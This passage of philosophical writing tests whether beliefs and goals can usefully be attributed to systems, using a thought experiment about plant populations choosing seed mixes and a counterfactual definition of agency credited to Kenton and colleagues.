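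Another reply is to apply Dennett's standard and attribute beliefs and goals only where this helps with prediction. It doesn't help with the clones, because the resulting description is neither shorter nor easier to use than one based on counting plants. To predict the clones' crops by counting plants, we need their three A-fractions and two of their starting shares, since the third share follows from the others. If we instead treat the population as a Bayesian that wants to grow, we need three hypotheses and two prior probabilities, which are the same five numbers.

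Under an earlier proposal, a system is an agent if its behaviour is easy to summarise by stating an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that a system with only one yes-or-no choice behaves so simply that stating an objective cannot shorten the description. They add that a rock that blocks a pipe by chance could still qualify, because the proposal depends only on what a system actually does. Their own test depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so it excludes the rock, the puddles and the single clone.

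The same idea suggests a test of whether a particular attribution is informative. We could work out a system's beliefs in one situation, change only what its actions achieve, and see whether the same beliefs predict what it does next. After two A years and then a B year, a grower who makes 60 percent A-seeds presumably thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the next year will be an A year. If the soil improves so that half of the mismatched seeds survive, we can predict that she will switch to 80 percent A-seeds, because better soil gives her no reason to change her beliefs about the weather.

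The population still makes 60 percent A-seeds. In the new soil, this crop is optimal only for a grower who believes the probability of an A year is 53 percent. To keep treating the population as a rational grower, we would have to say that its forecast fell from 60 to 53 percent when the soil changed, although no year had passed and the climate was the same. If we have to revise the belief whenever the payoffs change, we cannot use it to predict how the population will respond to those changes.

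An imaginary population could do better. Suppose the plants' roots shared a chemical record of past weather, and each plant set its mix of seeds according to this record and the quality of the soil. When the soil improved, the population might go from 60 to 80 percent A-seeds in its next crop, before any seed had died in the new conditions. Someone who understood the chemistry could predict this change, but so could someone who knew only what the population had seemed to expect and what its earlier crops had seemed to be for.
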